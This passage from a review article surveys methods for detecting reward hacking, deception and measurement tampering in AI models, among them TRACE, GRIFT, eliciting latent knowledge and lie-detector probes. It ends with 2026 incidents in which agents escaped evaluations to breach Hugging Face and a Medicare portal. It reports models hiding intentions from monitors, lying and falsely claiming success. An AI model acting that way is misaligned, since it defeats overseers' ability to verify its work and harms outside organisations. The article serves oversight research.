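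TRACE uses the verifier's decisions, which every developer has, without checking whether they are correct. It sets its alarm threshold at the average score of the model before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that that model did not hack. If the earlier model did hack, the threshold is too high and TRACE becomes less sensitive.

TRACE was tested on planted loopholes. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. Models learned to exploit the second loophole by reasoning normally and adding a minus sign at the end, which is nearly invisible when reading the reasoning. TRACE detected this because the models' answers were already negative when they were forced to answer early.

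To get the true labels for leaked answers, Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. If the model then failed, they counted its original success as a hack. In one test, on a mixture of problems with and without a leaked answer, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 for mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a chain-of-thought monitor that used a 72-billion-parameter model. For code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. Neither the length of the reasoning nor the KL divergence would have worked as a substitute, since both changed in much the same way in honest and hacking models.

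Two kinds of honest behaviour also raise the TRACE score. The first is overthinking, as when a model knows at once that 7 × 8 is 56 but spends three paragraphs checking it. That model would pass at every cut-off point. The researchers suggest measuring this effect on clean problems and adjusting the threshold, though they did not test the adjustment. The second is answering questions that are easy to guess, since a model with no idea of the answer to a true-or-false question passes half the time before it has reasoned at all.

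TRACE might also flag an honest model that improves a great deal, because problems that once took effort would become easy. The honest models in these experiments kept low scores throughout training, but they were small and the researchers had selected difficult problems. TRACE also has trouble detecting hacks that take substantial effort. These are often easier to catch by reading the model's reasoning, since a model that has to work through a loophole tends to write down the steps.

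### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, try to use a model's internal signals to tell whether it copied an answer or worked it out. For each response, they calculate the gradient that would make the model more likely to write the same text again. They hope this gradient will differ between copied and worked-out answers even when the text looks alike.

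A full gradient has billions of components, so the method, GRIFT, computes gradients only for a small set of parameters added to five of the model's layers. It compresses the result into a list of 1,024 numbers, called the fingerprint. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the fingerprints into two groups. An expert inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group contains the hacking responses. In the experiments, a language model did the expert's job without being told what the loophole was.

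Each response then gets a score based on its squared distances from the two centres, d₊ for the honest group and d₋ for the hacking group:

S = exp(−d₋) / (exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋)).

A response with d₋ = 0.2 and d₊ = 0.8 scores about 0.65, so it probably belongs with the hacks.

GRIFT's F1 scores were around 80% on both logic puzzles and code. TRACE scored about 60% on each, while a chain-of-thought monitor scored about 40% on the puzzles and 10% on the code. The comparison slightly favours GRIFT, because the other two methods had no inspected examples to learn from.

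Those 32 inspected responses also allow GRIFT to get around the proof by Moya and colleagues, which covers gradients too. The gradients can show that there are two groups, but inspection is needed to identify which one is hacking, and the inspections were not very accurate. At one point in the code experiment, the language model judged every inspected response in the "honest" group to be honest, but the test with wrong hints put that group's honest share at only 59%. The method still worked because the other group's honest share was much lower, at about 10%.

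The method also put honest responses among the hacks. In mathematics, they made up between 23% and 36% of the "hacking" group early in training. A correct but unusual solution could plausibly land there, since the method groups responses by their effect on the model and doesn't measure whether they are right. A run with no hacking would still produce two groups, and the developer would have to rely on the expert to notice that both were honest. When more than 90% of responses were hacks, the algorithm tended to divide the hacks between the two groups, and accuracy fell.

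The logic puzzles raise a further problem because they are multiple-choice questions with no planted loophole. Wang, Pham and colleagues counted a response as a hack if it reached the right answer through reasoning that GPT-5 judged faulty. A model that reasons sincerely, makes a mistake and happens to pick the right option is therefore counted as hacking. This hardly matters when choosing which responses to train on, since the reasoning is bad either way, but it matters when testing whether a model cheats, because it confuses hacks with honest failures, the same confusion Kezendirane set out to remove.

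Other monitors read a model's internal activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) describes a monitor trained on two versions of a model, one benign and one trained entirely on examples of reward hacking, then tested on versions trained on a mixture of benign and hacking examples. Like the probes researchers use to find out what a model believes, this monitor depends on correctly labelled training examples.

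### When the monitor becomes a training target

A developer with a working monitor will be tempted to penalise whatever it flags during training. Baker and colleagues found that this can help at first, but that with too much training a model can learn to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and continue hacking. A drop in flagged hacks therefore doesn't show whether the training has stopped the hacking or only hidden it.

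Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect the same to happen with TRACE, though they have not tested it. A model that loses reward for having its answer ready early could learn to reveal the hack only at the end of its reasoning.

Developers put some pressure on an agent's reasoning even if they never train on the monitor's verdicts. At OpenAI, engineers used the monitor's alarms to find and repair faulty training tasks. This leaves the hacks that the monitor misses, and training may favour those. Baker and colleagues have seen no evidence of this effect so far. Anwar and colleagues report that reasoning can become uninformative even without any pressure on it.

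As a remedy, Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that is closely tied to the output. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains of thought and 16 outputs. The method compares an output's probability given its own chain of thought with its average probability across all 16 chains. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is based on log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the output is equally probable whatever the reasoning, the reward is zero.

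Rewarding reasoning for being informative about the output requires no labels. In a task where the verifier accepted any negative number, this reward reduced hacking by a model that had otherwise learned to fool its monitor with genuine-looking reasoning. But because the reward is for information about the output in general, the reasoning could become much more informative about, say, an answer's format without becoming more informative about whether the answer is a hack.

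Using a detector to choose training examples puts milder pressure on a model to evade it. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped a training run on mathematics problems before hacking became dominant, filtered the model's accepted responses with GRIFT and trained on the rest. True accuracy reached 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose the responses at random and 48.4% for a model trained without the loophole. They filtered only once, so the result doesn't show whether a model would learn to evade the filter over many rounds.

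OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its model card reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though most of the adversarial tests instructed the model to evade them. It has found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

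OpenAI also states that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety restrictions. This is reassuring only to the extent that the evaluators could detect violations without relying on the model's reasoning. Gizmodo reports that the company promised additional chain-of-thought monitoring for the release. The 95% figure from 2025 doesn't show how well that monitoring works, because it was measured on an earlier model and on two hacks that a text search could find. OpenAI would need to measure the monitor again on Astra, using hacks it can confirm by other means.

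## Measurement tampering and the model's own knowledge

A monitor can check a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. A more ambitious approach is to find out what the model knows about the result itself. A model that can predict what several sensors will show may contain information about what is really happening in front of them, even if no person knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) proposed training a model to report this information. If this worked, the model's own knowledge would replace the missing oracle.

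### The diamond in the vault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI runs it. The AI's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would show. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

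Because the ratings depend on the video, the search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. The video is a proxy for the true objective, which is the diamond's safety. More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

The predictor offers another way to check. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, it must take into account whatever makes the picture false. Christiano and colleagues treat such a correct prediction as good evidence that the AI knows about the tampering. They propose giving the predictor a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The owner would understand the answer even if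 the plan were too complicated to follow.

### Two reporters with the same training score

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. Suppose they collect 1,000 episodes in which a weak AI runs the vault. Its actions are easy to follow and its few attempts at tampering are obvious, so people label every episode correctly. They reward the reporter for matching these labels and hope it will also answer correctly about plans nobody can follow.

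Two different reporters would get all 1,000 answers right. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator ignores most of this information and works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would believe.

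| What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | No | No |
| A thief took it and tampered clumsily with the camera | No | No |
| A thief took it and tampered in a way no person would notice | No | Yes |

The two reporters answer differently only in the last row, and people can't label that case correctly for the training data, because they would label it "yes". If they mislabelled even a few such episodes, training would favour the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

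Christiano and colleagues think training could plausibly produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs. They still reject this simple method because they want one that works in the worst case. They worry that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to find a new one. A developer with a less demanding standard might reasonably try the simple method first, but could not confirm that it had worked on the cases that matter.

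They also looked for training data that would separate the reporters. One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, tamper in ways that would fool other people, and label the results. Suppose people could find 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 would be wrong about the diamond, and so would a reporter that imitates this viewer. But a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all 100 would match the operator's label. That reporter would fail only when the AI exploited something that no person understands.

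AI assistants could teach people more about the world so that they can label more cases correctly. However, the predictor learned through automatic adjustment of its parameters, and explaining what it learned to people might take far more computation. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed person the developer was able to train. People could also try to adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but that model might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch, and conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem in the worst case. Training would also need a built-in preference for the direct translator, and the methods they considered for creating one were also insufficient.

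### Four datasets with faked readings

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for studying the problem experimentally. Measurement tampering is a form of reward hacking in which an AI manipulates several measurements to make a failure look like a success. In each dataset, a text describes a situation, several yes-or-no measurements report on it, and a truth label records the real outcome.

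| Dataset | What the measurements check | What the truth label records |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The shine, hardness and printed contents of a list in a Python program | Whether the list still contains the diamond |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would learn from a bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Whether an AI in the story reaches its profit target |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Whether the original text met a certain condition |
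| Function correctness | Whether a program passes each of 5 to 10 tests | Whether the program is correct |

In one diamond program, a robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code overwrites the shine check and the printed contents. All three readings are good even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the readings and the outcome are both good. In the function dataset, a program that should add two numbers might instead double the first. It would pass tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so it would be accepted despite being wrong.

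Each dataset has a trusted set of easy cases in which the measurements always match the truth. These cases are like the vault episodes that people can judge. The remaining cases form the untrusted set, which contains both real and fake positives. A detector may learn from all the texts and measurements but not from the truth labels of the untrusted set. Its AUROC measures how well it ranks real positives above fake ones.

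The truth labels for the diamonds came from the program's final state. For the stories and the text properties, Roger and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as labels, so a detector that was right where GPT-4 was wrong would be scored as wrong. For the functions, they mostly relied on solutions written by GPT-4, which they estimate were wrong less than 5% of the time.

### Looking for failed attempts

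Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked inside it for a signal that tracked the real outcome. Because of this training, the model certainly also represents whether all the readings are good. On the trusted set, the readings are all good exactly when the real outcome is good, so a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) can learn to detect either one, and if it learns to detect good readings, it is a small version of the human simulator.

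One technique relies on tampering sometimes failing. A robber who fakes the hardness reading but forgets the printed contents, for example, leaves inconsistent readings. The technique trains a probe to tell such cases from trusted ones, then applies the probe to cases where all the readings are good. It assumes that successful tampering looks similar inside the model to failed tampering. An AI that almost never failed would provide few examples for training the probe.

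Dirtiness probing instead trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones. A third technique erases the direction in the model's activations that indicates whether all the readings are good. It then trains a probe to predict good readings on the trusted set, where the probe may have to rely on whatever represents the real outcome. Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict whether all the readings are good, but leaves out untrusted cases in which at least one was bad. This is meant to discourage the model from using evidence of tampering in that prediction.

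On the diamonds, all four techniques beat simple baselines, such as training on the trusted set alone. The paper's discussion of these results says the techniques fell well short of a probe trained on the truth labels, but a summary of the same results says they came close to it. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5 on the stories, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

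On the text properties, dirtiness probing beat the baselines. The probe for failed tampering beat them by a notable margin but still fell well short of a probe trained on the truth labels. On the functions, the dataset closest to a problem that developers already face, no technique improved much on the baselines. The model may have had too little knowledge of the functions, and these techniques can only extract knowledge that a model already has. Its AUROC for predicting individual test results was 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements, and even a probe trained on truth labels did badly.

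Roger and colleagues also point out that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the text and function datasets. They could not tell whether their techniques failed because of a real weakness or because the datasets were unrealistic.

Roger and colleagues also used truth labels to choose which techniques to include in the main text, though they tuned the training by how well the model predicted measurements, which doesn't require truth labels. A developer would have to choose a technique without those labels. On the diamonds dataset, the erasure technique overtook the others when fake positives were common relative to real ones, and a developer doesn't know that ratio.

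These 2023 results come from models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about what probes can find in current models. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the datasets. No AI in the study had learned to tamper or had an incentive to avoid detection.

### The impossibility theorem

In June 2026, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turned the informal argument about two reporters into a theorem. Its running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same reports, but nobody has measured sunshine. Sunshine is therefore latent for the developers, and the reward they give can't depend on it directly.

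The paper distinguishes truth from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if the AI considers it the most probable answer given what it has observed. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can make an honest call that is untrue. The paper proves that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding correct answers is therefore sensible, provided that the evaluator can recognise them.

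Let U be the training objective, Ũ some other goal, and S the set of conditions available during training.

- **Goal-environment ambiguity:** training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, in every condition in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** an agent misgeneralises if it is optimal for U in every training condition, but in new conditions it is optimal for Ũ and does very badly on U.

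The second definition is stricter than the one used for the CoinRun agent, whose behaviour only had to look goal-directed.

Suppose an AI learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer rewards each label that matches her own judgement. She is right about every piece of code used in training but would miss some subtle bugs elsewhere. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Let U reward the correct label and Ũ reward the label that the engineer would give.
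2. The engineer is always right in training, so the same labels are optimal for U and Ũ. Training is ambiguous between them.
3. An agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is therefore also optimal for U in training, and nothing in the rewards rules it out.
4. When this agent meets a bug that the engineer would miss, it labels the code correct.

The paper calls such an agent an evaluation simulator, a term that broadens "human simulator" to include automated evaluators. According to the theorem, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside S and the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are optimal in S.

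A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is dishonest. For instance, if an engineer always approves code with a certain timing bug, an agent gets the most reward by approving it too. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent can't learn to anticipate them.

### What the theorem leaves standing

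The main theorem depends heavily on the term "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, so the theorem is partly about what developers know. Real training methods probably favour some solutions over others, and the theorem would not apply to a developer with good evidence that a method favoured honest agents. The theorem also gives no probabilities, so an evaluation simulator could be the usual outcome of training or a very rare one.

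The theorem also assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside the training conditions. Better evaluators and wider training data would leave fewer such places, even if they couldn't eliminate them. The proof deals with agents that are optimal in every training condition, which real models are not. On the other hand, it sets aside ontology mismatch by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the real problem may be harder than the theorem's.

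The theorem covers training that depends only on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out feedback based on the agent's internal workings, which the paper suggests for future research. But the measurement-tampering probes illustrate that a developer with access to those workings still needs further information, such as disagreement between sensors after a failed tampering attempt, to separate what is true from what people would believe.

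Another approach still under consideration is to hope that honesty on easy questions will extend to hard ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that human approval doesn't indicate correctness. They name generalisation from easier tasks as one of the two leading ways to train AI systems for such work, the other being to improve the human feedback. They add that developers couldn't directly measure performance on the hard tasks, so they would have to predict how well the training generalises.

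### Lie detectors that decide who checks

More modestly, a developer could use a model's internal knowledge to decide which responses to check carefully. SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), which Cundy and Gleave introduced in 2025, is based on this idea. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of SOLiD at the research organisation FAR.AI on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion.

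The method has three steps:

1. Train a probe on the model's activations, using responses already labelled truthful or deceptive.
2. Run the probe on the responses that will become preference data. Send flagged responses to an expensive labeller who can recognise lies, and the rest to a cheap labeller who is often fooled.
3. Train a reward model on the resulting preferences, and train the AI against the reward model.

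The probe is not used after the second step, which reduces the risk that the AI will learn to hide lies from it. In the experiments, simple formulas stood in for both labellers. A lie that the probe missed beat the truthful response about 73% of the time, compared with about 12% for a lie that it flagged.

Hollinsworth and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the probe caught a fixed share of the lies in the preference data, known as the true-positive rate. They then measured undetected deception, the share of the trained model's responses that were deceptive and that the probe missed. At a true-positive rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The downward trend was reliable only at true-positive rates of 80% or more. The trend was noisier for Qwen and was not statistically significant at rates of 70% or below.

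Even the best of these results shows how optimisation weakens a detector. The probe caught 99% of the lies in the preference data, yet about one response in seven from the largest trained model was a lie that the probe missed. The few missed lies in the data usually won their comparisons, so the reward model could learn to favour them. The trained models told few lies that the probe could catch.

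The amount of undetected deception depended both on how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies and on how deceptive the model already was before reinforcement learning. In most comparisons, the two factors mattered about equally. The larger models were less deceptive to begin with, and training kept them close to that starting point, so a more effective probe isn't necessarily the reason they lie less.

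### Where the lie labels came from

The labels in the main experiments came from DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 conversations. Each has a user's question, two prepared responses (one truthful and one deceptive), and a system prompt containing both sensitive and ordinary facts. In one conversation, the system prompt includes the fact that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. She asks how the preparations are going, and the deceptive response reassures her without mentioning the leak.

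In this experiment, the system prompt determined what counted as true. The prepared responses were labelled truthful or deceptive according to the facts in it, and the simulated expert labeller relied on those labels. Another language model, GPT-4o, then judged whether the trained models' responses were deceptive. The researchers used truth labels to build the probe, set its threshold and check the result, though in deployment the probe would run without them.

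As Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge, every lie can be identified from the conversation, so a monitor that read the text would do better than the probe. The vault is a harder problem because the AI there knows something that doesn't appear in any text or video a person could check. Success on DolusChat doesn't show that a probe would find that kind of knowledge.

A developer may also lack truth labels for the task and have to train the probe on another dataset. The researchers tried MASK, which has 1,000 examples of models under pressure to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts, which has 612 simple statements. The table shows the false-positive rate on DolusChat when the probe caught 90% of the lies.

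| Probe's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

For every 1,000 honest Llama responses, the expensive labellers would have to check 3 with the matching probe and 140 with the one trained on simple statements. With Qwen and MASK, they would have to check at least 430. The transferred probes left only slightly more deception undetected than the matching one did, so their main drawback was the unnecessary checking. But a developer needs labelled examples from the target task to find out how much unnecessary checking there would be.

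A probe trained on text about the right topic can still perform poorly if a different model wrote that text. When trained on other AI models' responses, the probe flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's honest responses at high true-positive rates.

A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, penalises every flagged response instead of sending it to an expert. At high true-positive rates, it did about as well as the full method. The paper reports no loss even in a test where the probe flagged up to half of the honest responses, although FAR.AI's summary warns that high false-positive rates could make it do worse than the full method. A model that rarely deceives can still give poor answers. The smallest Qwen model began nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", apparently because that opening earned a high reward regardless of the content.

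### A judge who sees only part of the scene

A developer could keep the existing judge and try to work out what the judge believed when giving a score. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators, who watched on video, sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball and seemed to be holding it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such a score as a rating of what the judge thought had happened.

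They describe each episode by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. Let R(ω) be the value that the judge places on feature ω. The true value of an episode ξ and the score that the judge gives after seeing an observation o of it are

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω) and G_O(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω),

where λ is how far each feature is really present and ε is how far the judge believes it is.

Suppose the judge values a grasp at 10 and knocking the table at −4, but the developer knows neither number. In episode A, the hand knocks the table and stops in front of the ball. The judge believes the hand knocked the table and grasped the ball, and gives a score of 6. In episode B, the hand knocks the table and clearly misses the ball, and the judge gives a score of −4. A developer who knows what the judge believed can infer from B that a knock is worth −4, and then from A that a grasp is worth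 10. Episode A actually contained only a knock, so its true value is −4.

Ordinary training on feedback treats the judge's beliefs about what happened as correct, so the score of 6 for episode A rewards the robot for knocking the table with an empty hand.

The judge's scores don't always determine the values. If the judge had scored only episodes like A, values of 10 and −4 would fit the score of 6, but so would 2 and 4. These pairs give different scores to any episode in which the hand does only one of the two things. If a grasp and a knock could only happen together, this difference wouldn't matter. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if, for example, every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the judge's observations lead them to believe in.

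Nobody has a full list of the features that a person cares about, let alone a record of what they believed about each. Earlier work from 2024 represented a belief as a probability distribution over everything that might have happened, which is even harder to specify. Lang and Forré therefore allow a developer to use a substitute model of the judge's beliefs, provided that it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the substitute from the internal features of a large AI model, but this proposal is preliminary and has no experimental support.

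The method recovers what people value, but it needs λ, the facts about each episode, as an input. For a simulated robot hand, a program can read the ball's position. In the vault example, a developer who learned exactly how much the owner values the diamond's safety would still need a direct translator or a trustworthy audit to find out whether the diamond was there.

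## Live systems: false success reports and the 2026 agent incidents

A customer-service agent tells a customer that her refund is on its way, but no refund exists. The company sees only a reassuring message, much as the vault's owner sees a reassuring video. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this a false success and tests how well lightweight detectors and language-model judges can find it.

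### When an agent reports a success that did not happen

One set of test cases came from tau2-bench, which adds simulated telephone company customers to the airline and shop customers of its predecessor, τ-bench. Like τ-bench, it scores each run by the final state of a database. Models from eight families had failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, with the rest unclear. Human labels matched this sorting for 91.5% of a sample of 200.

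False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often concluded in its reasoning, without checking, that an action must have worked. False successes were nearly half of all failures on the airline and shop tasks but only 3% on the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Such checks may discourage false claims, though the evidence comes from one domain with 15 cases.

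The detector counts words and pairs of words in a run, gives more weight to unusual ones, and learns from the benchmark's labels which patterns go with false success. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. None of five language-model judges exceeded 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

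Advani identified the false successes by their wording, so the detector might have learned only those phrases. But hiding the 30 strongest trigger words made almost no difference to its performance, and a version that was never given the closing message did nearly as well.

The study also reports an AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email and payments. The agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, and the detector reads the sequence of commands they sent to the apps. The 0.95 measures how well the detector separates false successes from failures that the agent admitted, which a company could do by reading the agent's own entry. The company needs to know which claimed successes are real, and only the 0.83 figure is relevant to that.

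### Why the detector only decides what to check

A company can choose how many runs to send to human reviewers. The table shows the results on tau2-bench.

| Share of runs flagged | False successes caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

At the 10% setting, the strongest judge caught only 13% of the false successes. This comparison exaggerates the detector's advantage, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test cases and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of cases are false successes, even a perfect judge that can flag only 10% of cases will catch no more than 22% of the false successes. The judge was still poor, because only 58% of its alarms were correct, compared with 45% for random flagging. Of the detector's alarms, 50% were correct, about seven times the rate for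 random flagging.

Advani calls the detector "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor". In 1,000 runs, it would flag 100, 50 of them false successes, and miss another 20 false successes. If the company automatically reversed every flagged transaction, half of the reversals would be mistakes. A person or program still has to check the database, and the detector only shortens that search.

The detector also loses accuracy on a new kind of task. When trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the other way round, its AUROC was only about 0.69, because the two businesses use different vocabulary. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. However, if 7% of runs are false successes, someone has to check about 700 random runs to find 50 of them. A detector trained on runs by 2024 models also scored only 0.68 to 0.73 on runs by 2026 models.

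The benchmark's own check often can't label these examples in a live system. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that the environment there is the production system, where nobody should issue a refund just to grade an agent. A company can safely look up whether a refund exists, but it also needs to know whether the customer was owed that amount. That answer is available in a benchmark only because the designers wrote it down.

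Quinn and colleagues used labelled runs to write better instructions for a judge, which then works without access to the environment. The share of failed runs that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a difference of three runs.

The company can get some labels by waiting. If refunds normally reach a bank account within ten days, the company can then check which promised refunds arrived and use the results to retrain the detector or reset its threshold. This is too late to help the first customers, and it works only for outcomes that leave a record. Complaints are less reliable because they come only from customers who noticed the problem. If a third of the customers with missing refunds complain, the company will see only a third of the failures, and it can't estimate the total without knowing that share.

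### How OpenAI learned about Hugging Face

In the two most serious cases of 2026, agents harmed organisations that had never dealt with them. In one, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier signs that agents were leaving their permitted environment.

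| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp the significance of these messages |
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI raised an alert, and responders traced it to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
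| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage, and responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face's monitoring detected the break-in | Hugging Face contained it and published a disclosure |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity on its own systems | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

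These alerts did not require access to the true objective, because a security tool can detect that a program is probing a network without any information about the evaluation's intended goal. The alert of 27 June was correct, and the responders found the right evaluation, but they misjudged what the alert meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

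Information from outside tied the break-in to OpenAI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security signals, and the combination of signals exposed the attack. Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

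The alert of 19 July came six days after the break-in had ended and concerned separate activity inside OpenAI. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the attack to its models the next day.

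OpenAI's reasoning monitors, the kind of detector that had caught 95% of instances of two known hacks in its 2025 test, did not run on this evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Replaying the attack this way gives limited evidence. OpenAI had used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour, so the replay may partly test a monitor on the case that shaped it. It also can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms on harmless runs.

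METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page independent analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their mandate did not cover how OpenAI had handled the warnings in May and June.

### The Medicare breach that nobody noticed

Another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June (19 June in Australia) and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did not detect the agent, and neither did OpenAI at the time.

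OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November, describes a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened.

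The news took another month to reach Australia. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for tips from the public. Staff saw the message in a routine check the next day. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them, and took the portal offline that evening. OpenAI's email was itself a claim that the agency had to verify, which took most of a week.

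At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Outside reports are therefore valuable but incomplete evidence, because they depend on a victim who is watching and can tell an AI agent from any other visitor. A developer that receives no complaints can't conclude that its agents have caused no harm.

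Outsiders can sometimes detect misbehaviour from a public record, without relying on the victim to report it. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published a story about it, and that unnamed employees had told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

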